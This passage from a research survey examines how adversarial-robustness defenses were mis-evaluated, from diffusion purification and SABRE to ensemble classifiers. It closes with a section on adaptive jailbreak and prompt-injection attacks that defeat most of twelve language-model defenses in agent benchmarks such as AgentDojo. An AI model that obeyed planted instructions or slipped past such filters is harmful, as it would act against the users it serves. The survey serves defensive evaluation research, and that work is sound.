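Two further attacks gave similar results. *DiffAttack* (Kang, Song and Li, 2023) introduced an attack designed specifically for diffusion-based purification. *ADBM* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2024) used ordinary PGD but computed the gradient through all 100 denoising steps with gradient checkpointing, which stores only a few intermediate results and recalculates the rest when needed. The attack took 200 steps with 20 EOT samples each, or 200 × 20 × 100 = 400,000 passes through the diffusion model per image,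 and reduced accuracy to 45.83%. Doubling the samples gave 45.64% and doubling the steps gave 46.16%, so more samples or steps would not have helped.

| Test of DiffPure | Attack | Smaller classifier | Larger classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nie and colleagues | AutoAttack, adjoint gradients | 70.64% | 71.29% |
| Lee and Kim | PGD, surrogate gradients | 46.84% | 51.13% |
| *DiffAttack* | Purpose-built | 46.88% | 45.31% |
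| Li and colleagues | PGD, full gradients | – | 45.83% |

All four tests used CIFAR-10 and a budget of 8/255. Li and colleagues compare their 45.83% with the earlier 71.29% and 51.13%, so that figure almost certainly belongs to the larger classifier. Describing the correction as a fall from 70.64% to 45.83% mixes two classifiers, although this changes the size of the fall by less than a point. Nie and colleagues, Lee and Kim, and Li and colleagues each used 512 randomly chosen images, not necessarily the same ones, so each figure has a sampling standard error of about two points.

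The corrections reversed the original comparison. With the smaller classifier, DiffPure had appeared to beat adversarial training by five points. In Lee and Kim's tests, it was 19 points behind the best adversarially trained network, which had 66.01% accuracy under PGD.

Some figures also changed when later papers repeated them. *Diffusion-based Adversarial Purification from the Perspective of the Frequency Domain* (2025) lists DiffPure at 56.84 ± 0.59 under PGD, while Lee and Kim report 46.84 ± 1.44. The other DiffPure figures match, and the ±0.59 appears in the next row of Lee and Kim's table, for their own defense. This is probably a copying error, but it makes DiffPure look ten points stronger.

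### Errors in the checkpointing code

Gradient checkpointing gives the exact gradient only if the recalculated steps are identical to the original ones. In *DiffBreak*, Kassis, Hengartner and Yu (2024) examined earlier implementations and found problems in all of them. NeurIPS accepted the paper in 2025, and its latest revision dates from February 2026.

The first problem was rounding. A widely used software library stores the current time in the denoising process in its own number format, while checkpointing code may recalculate it as an ordinary number. The tiny differences add up over 100 steps. In an experiment on one CIFAR-10 image, the error grew as large as the correct gradient. Kassis and colleagues think several earlier attacks had this fault because those attacks probably used the library, which is weaker evidence than finding the fault in each attack's code.

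A second problem affects guided defenses such as GDMP, which compare the image with the original input during denoising to keep them similar. The input affects every step as well as the starting point, but earlier code left the later influence out of the gradient. The comparison enters each step as a gradient, so the attacker needs a gradient of a gradient, which standard software doesn't track by default. For GDMP, the resulting error was far larger than the correct gradient.

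The third was in the code for *DiffHammer* (2024), an attack by Wang, Fu and colleagues. The code ran the denoising process in small steps but computed the gradient as if the steps were twice as large. Lee and Kim's shortened process avoids this mismatch because it uses the same large steps for denoising and for computing the gradient.

Kassis and colleagues' replacement module, DiffGrad, stores the image after every denoising step and records the random numbers. In the backward pass, it recalculates one step at a time with the same times and random numbers, computes that step's gradient and discards the intermediate values. It also includes the extra gradient paths through the guidance. To verify the module, they checked that every recalculated image exactly matched the stored one. DiffGrad's gradients are also less noisy because it can process up to 128 random runs of a CIFAR-10 image at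 once, whereas earlier attacks typically averaged over 10 to 20.

DiffGrad's corrected gradients brought DiffPure's accuracy well below one earlier result, but not below the lowest already published. Liu and colleagues' full-gradient test, published in 2025, had left DiffPure with 62.11% accuracy on the smaller classifier. With DiffGrad, AutoAttack reduced this to 48.05% in only 10 steps, but the DiffAttack team and Lee and Kim had already reached about 47%. Kassis and colleagues describe their result as slightly better than Lee and Kim's, which they list as 48.28%, but Lee and Kim's paper gives 46.84%. Kassis and colleagues tested 256 images, far too few to distinguish 48.05% from either figure.

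The gains were clearer for guided defenses. GDMP's robust accuracy fell to 19.53%, below the 24.06% that Lee and Kim had found. MimicDiffusion, a later defense, starts from pure noise and uses the input only as guidance, so code that ignores the guidance gives an attacker no useful gradient. Its designers had reported 92.67%, which Kassis and colleagues reduced to 25.78%, even when they let the defense take a majority vote over 128 runs.

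They also dispute the theoretical argument that purification must remove an attacker's changes because a diffusion model produces only natural images. The denoiser is a neural network with flaws, and an attack with correct gradients can steer its output towards images that the classifier gets wrong. Their theorem describes what such an attack optimizes but doesn't prove that it will succeed, so the case against purification still depends on the experiments.

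### One run, the worst of several, or a majority vote

A randomized defense can classify the same image correctly on one run and wrongly on the next. Most early tests ran the defense once on each finished adversarial image. In the DiffHammer paper, Wang and colleagues ran it ten times and counted the attack as successful if any run gave a wrong answer. The repeated runs represent an attacker who can submit the same input several times before the system blocks further tries, as with login attempts.

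Suppose an image fools the defense with probability p on each independent run. The chance of at least one success in N tries is

1 − (1 − p)ᴺ

With p = 0.2 and N = 10, the chance of at least one misclassification is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%. A defense that classifies an image correctly four times out of five therefore offers little protection against an attacker who can submit that image ten times.

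Kassis and colleagues agree that one run is not enough and point out that many systems, such as spam filters, may not limit the number of tries. They propose that the defense itself classify several purified copies and return the most common answer. The table shows the chance that an attack succeeds under each rule. A majority vote counts as wrong if at least six of the ten runs are wrong.

| Chance of a wrong answer per run | One run | Any of ten runs | Majority of ten |
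|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 2% | 18% | under 0.1% |
| 20% | 20% | 89% | 0.6% |
| 80% | 80% | over 99.9% | 97% |

Compared with a single run, voting raises accuracy on images that the defense usually gets right and lowers it on images that the defense usually gets wrong. Voting also takes longer. On one high-end GPU, purification took 5.3 seconds for one copy, 6.5 seconds for ten and 26.5 seconds for 128.

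A single run per image is weak evidence about any particular image, but the average over many images is a fair estimate of how often an attacker succeeds with one submission. Kassis and colleagues therefore go too far in calling single-run scoring statistically invalid. Scoring by the worst of ten runs measures the same defense against an attacker with more tries, while taking a majority vote over runs changes the defense. A robustness claim for a random defense should therefore include how many tries the attacker gets and how many runs the defense combines.

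The next table shows the effect of the corrected gradients with the larger classifier. The "before" figures come from Wang and colleagues' tests.

| Defense | Attack | Worst of ten, before | Worst of ten, DiffGrad | Majority of ten, DiffGrad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiffPure | Standard | 36.91% | 17.19% | 39.45% |
| DiffPure | DiffAttack | 33.79% | 15.63% | 39.45% |
| DiffPure | DiffHammer | 22.66% | 10.16% | 38.28% |
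| GDMP | Standard | 31.05% | 7.03% | 16.80% |
| GDMP | DiffAttack | 37.70% | 3.91% | 14.45% |
| GDMP | DiffHammer | 27.54% | 7.81% | 25.39% |

In the two "standard" rows, the earlier attack was PGD and the later one was AutoAttack, so the gradients may not explain the whole difference. In the other rows, the attack was the same before and after the correction, and accuracy fell by 12 to 34 points.

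These worst-of-ten figures are harsher than the name suggests, because an image could face up to 1,000 runs. Kassis and colleagues checked ten runs after every step of a 100-step attack and stopped at the first wrong answer. An image with a 0.2% chance of error per run would fail at least once in 1,000 runs with probability 86%. They measured clean accuracy, 89.06% for DiffPure, with a single run per image, so some of the fall to 17.19% could reflect the extra runs rather than the attack. That share is probably small, because checking 128 runs per step instead of ten left accuracy at 17.58%. If many of the surviving images were occasionally misclassified, accuracy should have been much lower with 128 runs.

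Kassis and colleagues also argue that a standard attack with correct gradients makes specialized attacks on purification, such as DiffHammer, unnecessary. DiffHammer assumes that an attacker can fool some of a defense's random runs but not others, and it concentrates on those that can be fooled. Under majority voting, it was only three images better than the standard attack on DiffPure and clearly worse on GDMP. Its seven-point advantage in the worst-of-ten test on DiffPure amounts to 18 of 256 images, which is harder to attribute to chance, though Kassis and colleagues dismiss it as random variation.

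### The low-frequency attack and TARO

With a majority vote over 128 runs, DiffPure still had 47.72% accuracy against the standard attack at 8/255. Ordinary attacks alter neighboring pixels almost independently, and the defense's noise easily hides such fine patterns. Kassis and colleagues instead used a low-frequency attack, which passes the image through a series of filters that replace each pixel with a weighted average of its surroundings. The attack chooses the weights separately for every pixel, producing smooth changes that survive the noise. Under this attack, DiffPure's accuracy with majority voting fell to about 3% on CIFAR-10 and to zero on ImageNet.

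This attack limits LPIPS, a learned measure of how different two images look to people, to 0.05, but doesn't limit how much any pixel may change. The result therefore doesn't refute a claim about pixel changes within 8/255, but it does count against Nie and colleagues' broader claim that purification can protect against unfamiliar attacks. They had supported that claim with a test on slightly warped images.

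In May 2026 Wesego and Rooshenas (2026), in *TARO*, reported a purification defense that kept 90.10% accuracy under the low-frequency attack, while a version of DiffPure had 0%. TARO adjusts the input image repeatedly. At each step it adds a small amount of noise to one copy and a larger amount to another, then denoises both. The lightly noised copy gives a fine estimate with more detail, and the heavily noised copy gives a coarse estimate with less of the attacker's influence. TARO then moves the image towards

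target = coarse + γ · (fine − coarse)

With γ = 1, the target is the fine estimate. Values around 1.5, which exaggerate the difference between the two, worked best against changes that are limited in size at each pixel. The 90.10% figure comes from a hybrid version that also uses a second network trained to recognize adversarial changes.

Wesego and Rooshenas attacked the complete system and averaged over its randomness, so the test was adaptive to that extent. Computing the gradient is harder, because each adjustment depends on the input and an attacker has to track that dependence through the whole series. The default setting in PyTorch, a common machine learning library, discards it. Wesego and Rooshenas explain this problem clearly, and by restoring the missing part of the gradient they reduced the accuracy of CLIPure, another defense that adjusts the image repeatedly, from a reported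 91.1% to 0%.

Their main tests of TARO nevertheless use a one-step approximation of the gradient. Under PGD with this approximation, the basic version had 88.27% accuracy at 8/255. When they ran AutoAttack through the whole series of adjustments on 128 images, its accuracy was 71.09%. The hybrid's accuracy was similar in both tests, at 86.91% and 87.50%. But Lee and Kim had found AutoAttack much weaker than PGD against random purification, so full-gradient PGD would have been a better check.

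For the low-frequency test, Wesego and Rooshenas report using 100 attack steps, 20 EOT samples and three trials on 64 images, but they don't say whether the gradient went through every adjustment. The result gives reason to suspect that it didn't. Against DiffPure, the low-frequency attack is far more destructive than the standard one, yet the hybrid scored higher under it than under PGD at 8/255. The hybrid may be unusually good at removing smooth changes, or the attack may have failed to optimize.

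They also made low-frequency adversarial images against DiffPure and transferred them to the hybrid, which classified 94.7% correctly. Transferred images are a weak test of a defense that cleans images differently. A more convincing test would run the low-frequency attack through the complete series of adjustments, after confirming that the attack can find an adversarial image planted within its limits.

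## 2024 to 2025: coding errors in a defense's evaluation and in a re-evaluation

Coding errors distorted the purification results over several papers. In two disputes from 2024, a single faulty line of code changed a result almost completely. SABRE's designers made such an error when testing their own defense and greatly overstated its robustness. In the other, experienced re-evaluators underestimated the robustness of someone else's defense because of an error in their attack code.

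### Warning signs in SABRE's results

SABRE transforms each image to remove adversarial changes, then passes it to an ordinary classifier. IEEE S&P, a leading security conference, accepted the SABRE paper for 2024. *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses* (Carlini, 2024) lists several signs in the published results that the tests had gone wrong, all of which a reader could have spotted without running any code.

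The first is the accuracy on MNIST at a budget of 0.5. Carlini's blog post about the case gives the reported figure as over 60%, and the paper quotes about 92.66%. Both are far above the solid-gray bound of about 10%.

The second is a result in which SABRE classified 83% of images correctly without an attack and 94% under attack. Accuracy under attack cannot exceed clean accuracy. SABRE's designers replied that the defense removes noise from its input, and that this makes the classifier more accurate. That might explain why the altered images were easier to classify, but it doesn't make the 94% figure valid. As Carlini points out, an "attack" that returned every image unchanged would have left accuracy at 83%, and so been stronger than the paper's attacks.

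The third concerns the comparison with earlier work. SABRE's designers reported about 30% accuracy on MNIST for adversarial training, where Carlini would expect over 90%. A weak attack can't have caused this, because weak attacks make a model look better than it is. The designers either trained the comparison network badly or tested it wrongly. The low figure also made SABRE look like a much larger advance. Accuracy figures for adversarial training on MNIST had been available since 2017, so a reviewer could have checked this one in a few minutes.

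The year before, the same conference had accepted a paper on another defense with even stranger results. The paper reported that an attacker allowed to change each pixel by up to 2.5 succeeded only about 30% of the time, although pixel values run only from 0 to 1 and a change of up to 1 per pixel is enough to turn any image into any other. It also reported that the classifier withstood an attacker who could overwrite the central 90% of the picture, which in MNIST contains almost the entire digit.

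### The BPDA wrapper

The problem came from BPDA, which SABRE's designers used in their evaluation code. BPDA replaces a component's gradient with that of a simple substitute. They applied it to the whole transformation, even though the transformation's own gradient was usable, so the attack used a worse gradient.

Suppose, as an artificial example, that a defense inverts the image, so that g(x) = 1 − x. The true derivative is −1, but the usual BPDA substitute assumes that g(x) ≈ x, with a derivative of +1. An attack that uses this substitute will move every pixel in the wrong direction and make the classifier more confident of the right answer. SABRE's transformation is more complicated, but a substitute gradient for it is likewise useful only if it is better than the one it replaces.

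Carlini deleted the wrapper by editing one line of the designers' code and left the rest of the attack unchanged. SABRE's accuracy fell to 0%.

The mistake is easy to overlook because using BPDA makes an evaluation look thorough. A reviewer with a checklist would have seen that the designers had tried an adaptive technique. The simplest protection, which requires only one extra run, is to try the attack both with and without the substitute gradient and count an image as robust only if both attacks fail.

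### Three later releases

SABRE's designers replied that the code they had first released was incomplete and sent a new version, which included a step the paper had not described: rounding the pixel values. The number of decimal places depends on the perturbation budget. Under the code's formula, the defense rounds every pixel to 0 or 1 when the budget is 0.3, and to the nearest tenth when it is 8/255.

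Rounding could give some real protection on MNIST. A black pixel that an attacker has raised to 0.3 rounds back to 0, and a white one lowered to 0.7 rounds back to 1. The attacker can change the rounded value only of pixels that started between 0.2 and 0.8, and most MNIST pixels are nearly black or nearly white. On color photographs, rounding may do more harm than good. A pixel at 0.04 rounds to 0, but an attacker who moves it to 0.06 makes it round to 0.1, so a change of 0.02 becomes a change of 0.1. If pixel values were evenly spread, an attacker with a budget of 8/255 could push about 63% of them across a rounding boundary.

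Because the rounding depends on the attack budget, a curve of accuracy against budget for this version would show results for several different defenses, each configured for the budget used to attack it.

BPDA is meant for operations such as rounding, but the designers had not used it for the rounding step in the new code. The original code had a BPDA wrapper in the wrong place. Carlini added one around the rounding step, again by editing one line, and accuracy fell below the baseline.

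Carlini told the designers about the second attack in March 2024. They answered that this fix was incomplete too and needed a further adjustment to work on CIFAR-10. Over the next six weeks, Carlini emailed them six times to ask for the code or a description of the change, and also asked the conference's program chairs for help. Carlini received nothing to test and published on May 6, two weeks before the conference. Three weeks later, the designers sent a version that differed from the previous one by about 300 lines. Carlini disabled one line during the attack, and accuracy again fell to 0%. The last revision of *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses*, from July 1, covers a third later release, which Carlini also broke.

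The designers left the extra steps out of the paper because they considered them implementation details that were not fundamental to the method, and because conference papers have strict page limits. Carlini accepts that research code can contain bugs, especially after someone has tidied it up for release. But if the rounding step were only an implementation detail, the version without it should have been robust, and it had 0% accuracy. The paper should have described any step that the defense's robustness depends on.

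The dispute also shows why a robustness claim has to refer to one fixed system. Each release was a new, unevaluated defense, and breaking one did not show whether the next would hold. Carlini could keep breaking them only because each attack took one line of code. If every release had required several days of work, as some of the attacks on graph networks did, the designers could have maintained the claim almost indefinitely by revising the code. The people who revise a defense therefore have to show that the new version works.

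### How "Ensemble everything everywhere" works

The second dispute concerns a more original defense. *Ensemble everything everywhere* (Fort and Lakshminarayanan, 2024) combined two ideas to make a classifier robust without adversarial training.

The first is to show the network several versions of the image at once. For CIFAR-10, whose pictures are 32 pixels wide, the defense also makes copies at 16, 8 and 4 pixels and enlarges them to the same size. It adds random noise to each copy, shifts it by up to three pixels, and slightly changes the contrast and color. The network receives the four copies stacked as a single input. Fort and Lakshminarayanan took the idea from human vision, in which the eyes constantly make small movements and see most of a scene blurred.

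The second is to combine predictions from the network's inner layers. When an attack makes a network label a dog as a car, the early and middle layers mostly still respond as they would to a dog. Fort and Lakshminarayanan therefore trained a small classifier on each layer. If they had simply averaged the classifiers' scores, an attacker could have fooled one layer very strongly and outweighed the rest, so they combined the scores with a method called CrossMax instead.

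1. From each predictor's scores, subtract that predictor's highest score.
2. From each class's scores, subtract the highest score that any predictor now gives that class.
3. For each class, take the median over the predictors (or the third-highest value, when the predictors are layers of one network).

The class with the highest result wins. In this example an attacker has fooled one of three predictors.

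| Predictor | Dog | Car | Dog after steps 1 and 2 | Car after steps 1 and 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 3 | 0 | −2 |
| B | 4 | 2 | 0 | −2 |
| C (fooled) | 0 | 20 | −20 | 0 |
| Combined | 3 (average) | 8.3 (average) | 0 (median) | −2 (median) |

Averaging gives "car", and CrossMax gives "dog". (Step 2 makes no difference here, because the highest score for both classes is already 0.)

The median hinders gradient attacks because the combined score for a class depends mainly on whichever predictor is in the middle. If the attack changes that predictor's score enough, another takes its place, and the gradient changes abruptly. Fort and Lakshminarayanan intended this, and describe the attacker's position as "cat-and-mouse-like". But an obstacle of this kind can stop an attack without removing any adversarial images, as k-WTA had shown in 2020. Its gradients also jump whenever a different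 unit ranks among the highest.

### Reported results and early doubts

The strongest version without adversarial training combined three such networks. Fort and Lakshminarayanan reported robust accuracy for it of 71.88% on CIFAR-10 and 48.16% on CIFAR-100, a similar set of pictures in 100 classes. The best entries on RobustBench at the time had 73.71% and 42.67%. Adding a little adversarial training raised the defense's accuracy to 78.13% and 51.28%. All these figures come from the version of AutoAttack for randomized models at 8/255.

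The CIFAR-10 results come from only 128 images, so the standard error is about four points, too large to show whether 78.13% was really better than 73.71%. During the AutoAttack runs, the accuracy of the version without adversarial training fell to 68.75% on CIFAR-10 and 37.32% on CIFAR-100. The higher published figures seem to come from running the finished adversarial images through the random model once more, so an image it had misclassified during the attack could still be counted as correct. For a single network with only the multi-resolution input, accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 41.44% with this extra run and 21.88% without it. Without the extra run, the lead over the best CIFAR-100 model disappears.

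Fort and Lakshminarayanan thought it very unlikely that their method was masking gradients. They tried CrossMax with its subtractions left out or in reverse order, and only the full procedure in the right order gave much robustness. They also found that attacking their networks towards a given class produced changes that people could recognize as resembling that class, whereas attacks on ordinary networks produce what looks like noise. They proposed that a model whose adversarial images look meaningful to people will also be robust.

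Two of their other findings suggested the opposite. First, the networks became robust only when trained with a very low learning rate, and the robustness peaked early and then declined. The slowly trained front ends that Boytsov and colleagues studied had shown gradient masking under similar conditions. Second, combining the same network's states after its last three rounds of training raised CIFAR-10 accuracy from 41.44% to 67.97%, which Fort and Lakshminarayanan found somewhat surprising. Three nearly identical networks should share most of their weaknesses, so an improvement this large suggests that the combination was interfering with the attack.

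Keller Jordan, in *Evaluate-CrossMax-Ensemble*, tested that suspicion on CrossMax alone, using ten ordinary networks and no multi-resolution input. The CrossMax ensemble kept 77.8% accuracy when PGD targeted it directly. Jordan then used PGD to attack a plain ensemble of the same ten networks. On the resulting images, accuracy was 2.4% for the plain ensemble and 2.2% for the CrossMax ensemble. The plain ensemble kept 78.4% accuracy on the images from the first attack, so the attack through CrossMax had evidently failed to find images that would fool even an undefended model.

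Fort and Lakshminarayanan had tested ten combined networks with a stronger attack than PGD and, by Jordan's account, reported only about 17%. So they had not overstated this part of the defense by anywhere near 75 points. Jordan's test also leaves open whether the multi-resolution input adds real robustness.

### A budget that grew with every round

In November 2024, Zhang, Nikolić, Carlini and Tramèr reported in *Gradient Masking All-at-Once* that an adaptive attack reduced the complete defense's robust accuracy to nearly zero. Carlini and Tramèr were highly experienced in re-evaluating defenses. Carlini had broken SABRE that spring, and Tramèr had led the 2020 study of thirteen defenses.

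Fort tried to reproduce the attack with new code that tracked the size of every change, but could not get the same results. In *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles*, Fort (2025) traces the difference to an error in the attackers' code. The attack ran PGD in up to 20 rounds, and the code correctly kept each pixel within 8/255 of the image that the round started from. But from the second round on, each round started from the previous round's output instead of the original image, so it could change each pixel by up to another 8/255.

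Fort measured the largest pixel change after each of the first four rounds as 8, 15.8, 23.6 and 30.54 on the 0 to 255 scale. The change grew by about 8 per round, and at that rate the limit after 20 rounds would be 160. One of the attackers' images differed from its original by 83, which is plainly visible.

A limit of 160/255 is about 0.63 of the full range, well above what an attacker needs to turn any picture gray. The limit first becomes large enough for this in the sixteenth round. From then on, an attacker could reduce even a perfect classifier to 10% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 1% on CIFAR-100, so a result near zero in the late rounds was no evidence about this particular defense.

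The error is similar to measuring each PGD step from the previous position, but it is harder to see. The PGD function itself was correct, and the fault was in the loop that called it. Comparing the final images with the original test set would have revealed the error immediately.

Zhang confirmed the error by email on December 10, 2024. Two days later, Florian Tramèr (2024) acknowledged it on Bluesky as "an unfortunate mistake". Tramèr said the conclusions would not change drastically, because a transfer attack had still shown significant gradient masking. He estimated the defense's true robustness at about 15% at most.

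### The corrected attack, step by step

The corrected version appeared in February 2025 under a new title, *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*. The figures below are for CIFAR-10 at 8/255, with every change measured from the original image.

| Attack | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 88.9% |
| AutoAttack | 61.8% |
| PGD | 54.0% |
| Adding transfer from a simplified model | 32.6% |
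| Adding EOT | 27.5% |
| After tuning | 11.3% |

Plain PGD beat AutoAttack by nearly eight points, although AutoAttack includes two improved versions of PGD. Lee and Kim had also found PGD more effective than AutoAttack against diffusion-based purification. A likely reason is that random fluctuations in the loss disrupt AutoAttack's progress checks, causing it to reduce its step size too soon. When a simpler attack outperforms a better one, the evaluator should suspect that the defense is interfering with the better attack.

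**Transfer from a simplified model.** Zhang and colleagues next made adversarial images on a simpler version of the defense and tested them on the real one, much as Jordan had done with CrossMax. Transferred images should lower accuracy less than a direct attack does, but these images, which were within the budget, lowered it by a further 21 points. This is strong evidence that the complete defense was masking its gradients.

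Averaging gradients over the random noise, shifts and color changes, a technique called expectation over transformation (EOT), lowered accuracy by only five more points, so randomness was a smaller obstacle to the attack than the way the defense combined its predictions.

Tuning the attack, which already included a substitute model and EOT, then reduced the remaining accuracy from 27.5% to 11.3%. Many evaluators would have stopped before this step. The 11.3% is still an upper bound on the defense's robust accuracy.

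Under the corrected attack, the defense's accuracy on CIFAR-100 was about 14%, in line with Tramèr's estimate. The coding error in the re-evaluation had made a mostly broken defense look completely broken. The reported robustness was still far too high, which was the point of the re-evaluation's first version.

These figures come from 100 test images. Zhang and colleagues give each one with a ± range, but the range describes how much the result varied over ten runs of the random defense. It doesn't include the uncertainty from having chosen those 100 images and not others. For an accuracy p on n images, the standard error from sampling is at most about

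√( p(1 − p) / n )

With p = 0.113 and n = 100, the standard error is 3.2 percentage points, and a 95% interval runs from roughly 6% to 19%. A sample of this size can't distinguish 11.3% from 8% or 14%, but the fall from 61.8% is far too large to be explained by sampling error.

Differences between attacks on the same images are more certain than the separate figures, because an unusually easy or hard set of images affects both attacks. If tuning caused about 16 new failures in 100 images and reversed none, the difference has a standard error of 3.7 points, so the gain is clear. The five-point gain from EOT has a standard error of at least 2.2 points, so it is much less certain. With 1,000 images, all these errors would be about a third as large, but evaluators often use only 100 because an attack that averages over many random runs is slow.

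### Fort's reply

Fort's note dates from January 2025, before the corrected figures came out, and makes two arguments in the defense's favor.

The first is that the attackers had tested a weak version, a model from a public notebook that Fort had written as a quick demonstration. Fort ran a properly limited adaptive attack on a stronger network, which combines predictions from all 54 layers, and measured a preliminary accuracy of over 20% on CIFAR-100.

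The complaint about the model is reasonable, since a re-evaluation should attack the best version available. But the 20% gives the original claim little support. Fort's own measurement is less than half the 46.29% that Fort and Lakshminarayanan had reported for a single network of this kind, and well below the 42.67% of the best earlier model. The note doesn't give the number of test images or the attack's settings, and a better attack might lower the figure further. Zhang and colleagues had gained 16 points on CIFAR-10 after their own tuning step.

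Fort's second argument is that it makes little sense to count a model's answer as a failure if the attack changes people's answer too. Fort found that successful attacks on the strong network quite often altered what a picture showed, although everyone who uses a budget of 8/255 assumes that such a change never does. At a lecture in Lausanne in November 2024, Fort showed the audience two attacked images and a short list of classes. Most people took an altered house for a road and an altered sea for a mountain, as the model had.

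Two pictures the speaker picked, shown with a short list of possible answers, are weak evidence. There is better evidence for a different model. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) studied the adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network with 73.71% robust accuracy that Fort and Lakshminarayanan had compared their defense to. Under AutoAttack, the network misclassified 2,629 of the 10,000 test images. Three members of the research team and GPT-4 classified the altered versions of those images. Bartoldson and colleagues counted an image as valid if at least two of the four classified it correctly, or if one person did with high confidence.

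By that rule, 727 of the 2,629 images were invalid, or about 28%. In 39% of the invalid images, the network and most of the people made the same wrong choice, which is the effect Fort describes. The rest no longer showed anything clearly. If people got all the remaining test images right, their average accuracy on the whole attacked set would be 90.46%. Bartoldson and colleagues had separately predicted that adversarial training would level off near 90%, based on how robustness grows with the size of the network and its training data.

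So Fort is right that some attacks at 8/255 change what people see in pictures this small. The study is limited because all three people worked on the project. They also misclassified some of the same images before the attack, so the attack did not cause all 727.

It is harder to conclude from this premise that the ensemble is robust. Removing the invalid images raised the accuracy of Bartoldson and colleagues' network from 73.71% to 79.49%. If the same share of the CIFAR-10 ensemble's failures, 28%, were invalid, its accuracy would rise from 11.3% to about 15%. The ensemble's true share could be higher, because its adversarial images are supposed to be unusually meaningful. Nobody has measured it, but it would have to be far higher than 28% to bring the ensemble close to its reported accuracy.

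Removing an image altogether also favors the model. The attack produced only one altered version of each picture. Even if that version looks like a road, another version within the same budget may still look like a house and fool the model. Showing that the model and people agree would require searching for adversarial images that people still classify correctly and failing to find any. Adversarial images that look meaningful are weak evidence of robustness because a robustness claim covers every image the attack could have found, not only the ones it did find.

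### Scoring with a separate script

In the corrected version, Zhang and colleagues measure the attack's success with a separate script instead of the attack code itself. The attack code saves its adversarial images to a file. The script then loads that file, the original test images and the original defense, and uses them to calculate the accuracy.

This makes the budget easy to verify. The script can compare each saved image with the untouched original and reject it if any pixel differs by more than 8/255, regardless of how many rounds the attack ran or what it treated as its starting point. This check would have rejected any image from the faulty attack that had gone through more than one or two rounds.

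Testing the saved images on the original defense also protects against errors in the attacker's copy of the model. An attacker may simplify a model to attack it, or rebuild it incorrectly, as happened in the re-test of SAP that Dhillon and Carlini corrected in 2020. An error in the copy can weaken the attack but can't create a false success, because the images have to fool the designers' own model.

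The script produces a file that other people can check. Fort had to rewrite the attack and then read through a private code repository to find out why the results differed. With the saved images, subtracting one array from another would have been enough. The script does not protect against a weak attack, however. SABRE's designers could have saved their images and scored them separately, and every image would have been within the budget and still failed to fool the model.

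## 2025 to 2026: re-testing language model defenses against adaptive attackers

SABRE's designers at least tried to attack their own defense, but many designers of language model defenses have tested them only against a fixed list of known attacks. One kind of attack is a jailbreak, in which the user tries to get help that the model's developer wants it to refuse, such as instructions for building a weapon. Refusing is usually the right response. Another is a prompt injection, in which someone other than the user plants instructions in something the model reads while doing the user's task, such as a web page or an email. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) points out that refusing is not enough against a prompt injection, because the model should ignore the planted instructions and still finish the user's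 task.

Prompt injections are most dangerous for agents, which are language models that can use tools such as email or online banking. Researchers often test agents in AgentDojo, a simulated environment where an agent does office, travel or banking tasks and comes across text planted by an attacker. The attack succeeds if the agent takes the action the attacker wanted.

### Why fixed attack lists became the usual test

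According to *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025), designers of defenses reused prompts that had worked against earlier models, or ran a general-purpose attack with little compute, because strong attacks on text take so much computation or human effort. Against image classifiers, PGD needs little compute and is far more effective than any person. Text has no equivalent of a tiny pixel change, and a small change of wording can have large, unpredictable effects, so gradients are a poor guide. GCG, a well-known gradient attack on text, makes 512 queries at each of 500 steps, or 256,000 in all, to optimize a string of 20 tokens (words or parts of words). People often succeed by trial and error where automated attacks fail, but large tests with people are expensive.

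Fixed lists of attacks also make defenses easy to compare. *AgentSecBench* (2026), a benchmark for agents, leaves out adaptive attackers and gives every defense the same attacks, on the grounds that a comparison means little if one defense faces a stronger attack than another. *AdversariaLLM* (2025) notes that language models have no natural counterpart to the perturbation budget for images, so researchers compare attacks under differing limits on queries, computation or time.

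AutoAttack also standardized testing, but it searches for new adversarial images for each model, whereas designers can train their defenses on a fixed list of prompts.

### Twelve defenses

In October 2025, Nasr and colleagues re-tested twelve defenses of four types:

- Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching and RPO add instructions or markers to the prompt.
- Circuit Breakers, StruQ and Meta SecAlign train the model on examples of attacks.
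- Protect AI, PromptGuard, PIGuard and Model Armor use a separate classifier to screen text.
- Data Sentinel and MELON run a hidden check that the attacker is not supposed to know about.

For each defense, the researchers chose the attacks they expected to work best from four kinds: gradient methods, reinforcement learning, automated search guided by a language model, and attacks written by people in a competition with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. They checked the successful attacks by hand because automatic scoring can be unreliable.

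The original papers reported attack success rates near zero for most of the twelve defenses, but the new attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. The success rate against Meta SecAlign on AgentDojo rose from a reported 2% to 96%. Nasr and colleagues measured rates as low as 1% against Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching with AgentDojo's fixed attack, and at least 95% with the search. PIGuard did better than the other filters, but the search still succeeded against it 71% of the time.

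These headline figures depend heavily on the underlying model. The table shows success rates on 80 AgentDojo scenarios, first for the fixed attack and then for the search.

| Defense | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-5 Mini | Meta SecAlign 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% → 100% | 0% → 75% | 5% → 96% |
| Spotlighting | 28% → 99% | 0% → 47% | 1% → 99% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 21% → 95% | 0% → 69% | 4% → 99% |
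| PIGuard | 0% → 71% | 0% → 49% | 0% → 64% |
| MELON | 0% → 89% | 0% → 71% | 0% → 84% |

The 1% figure comes from testing Spotlighting on Meta SecAlign, a model its developers had already trained to resist prompt injections. Without Spotlighting, the fixed attack succeeded only 5% of the time on this model. On Gemini 2.5 Pro, Spotlighting barely affected even the fixed attack. A low success rate on a fixed list of attacks may therefore be weak evidence about the defense.

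GPT-5 Mini resisted better than the other models. The search's success rate on it never exceeded 81% with any defense, and Spotlighting lowered the rate from 75% to 47%. Nasr and colleagues believe that a larger budget would also raise the success rate on GPT-5 Mini, but they did not test this.

On another model, Llama 3.3 70B, the search succeeded against MELON 76% of the time when the attacker had no information about the defense and 95% of the time when the attacker had full knowledge of how it works.

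### People and automated search

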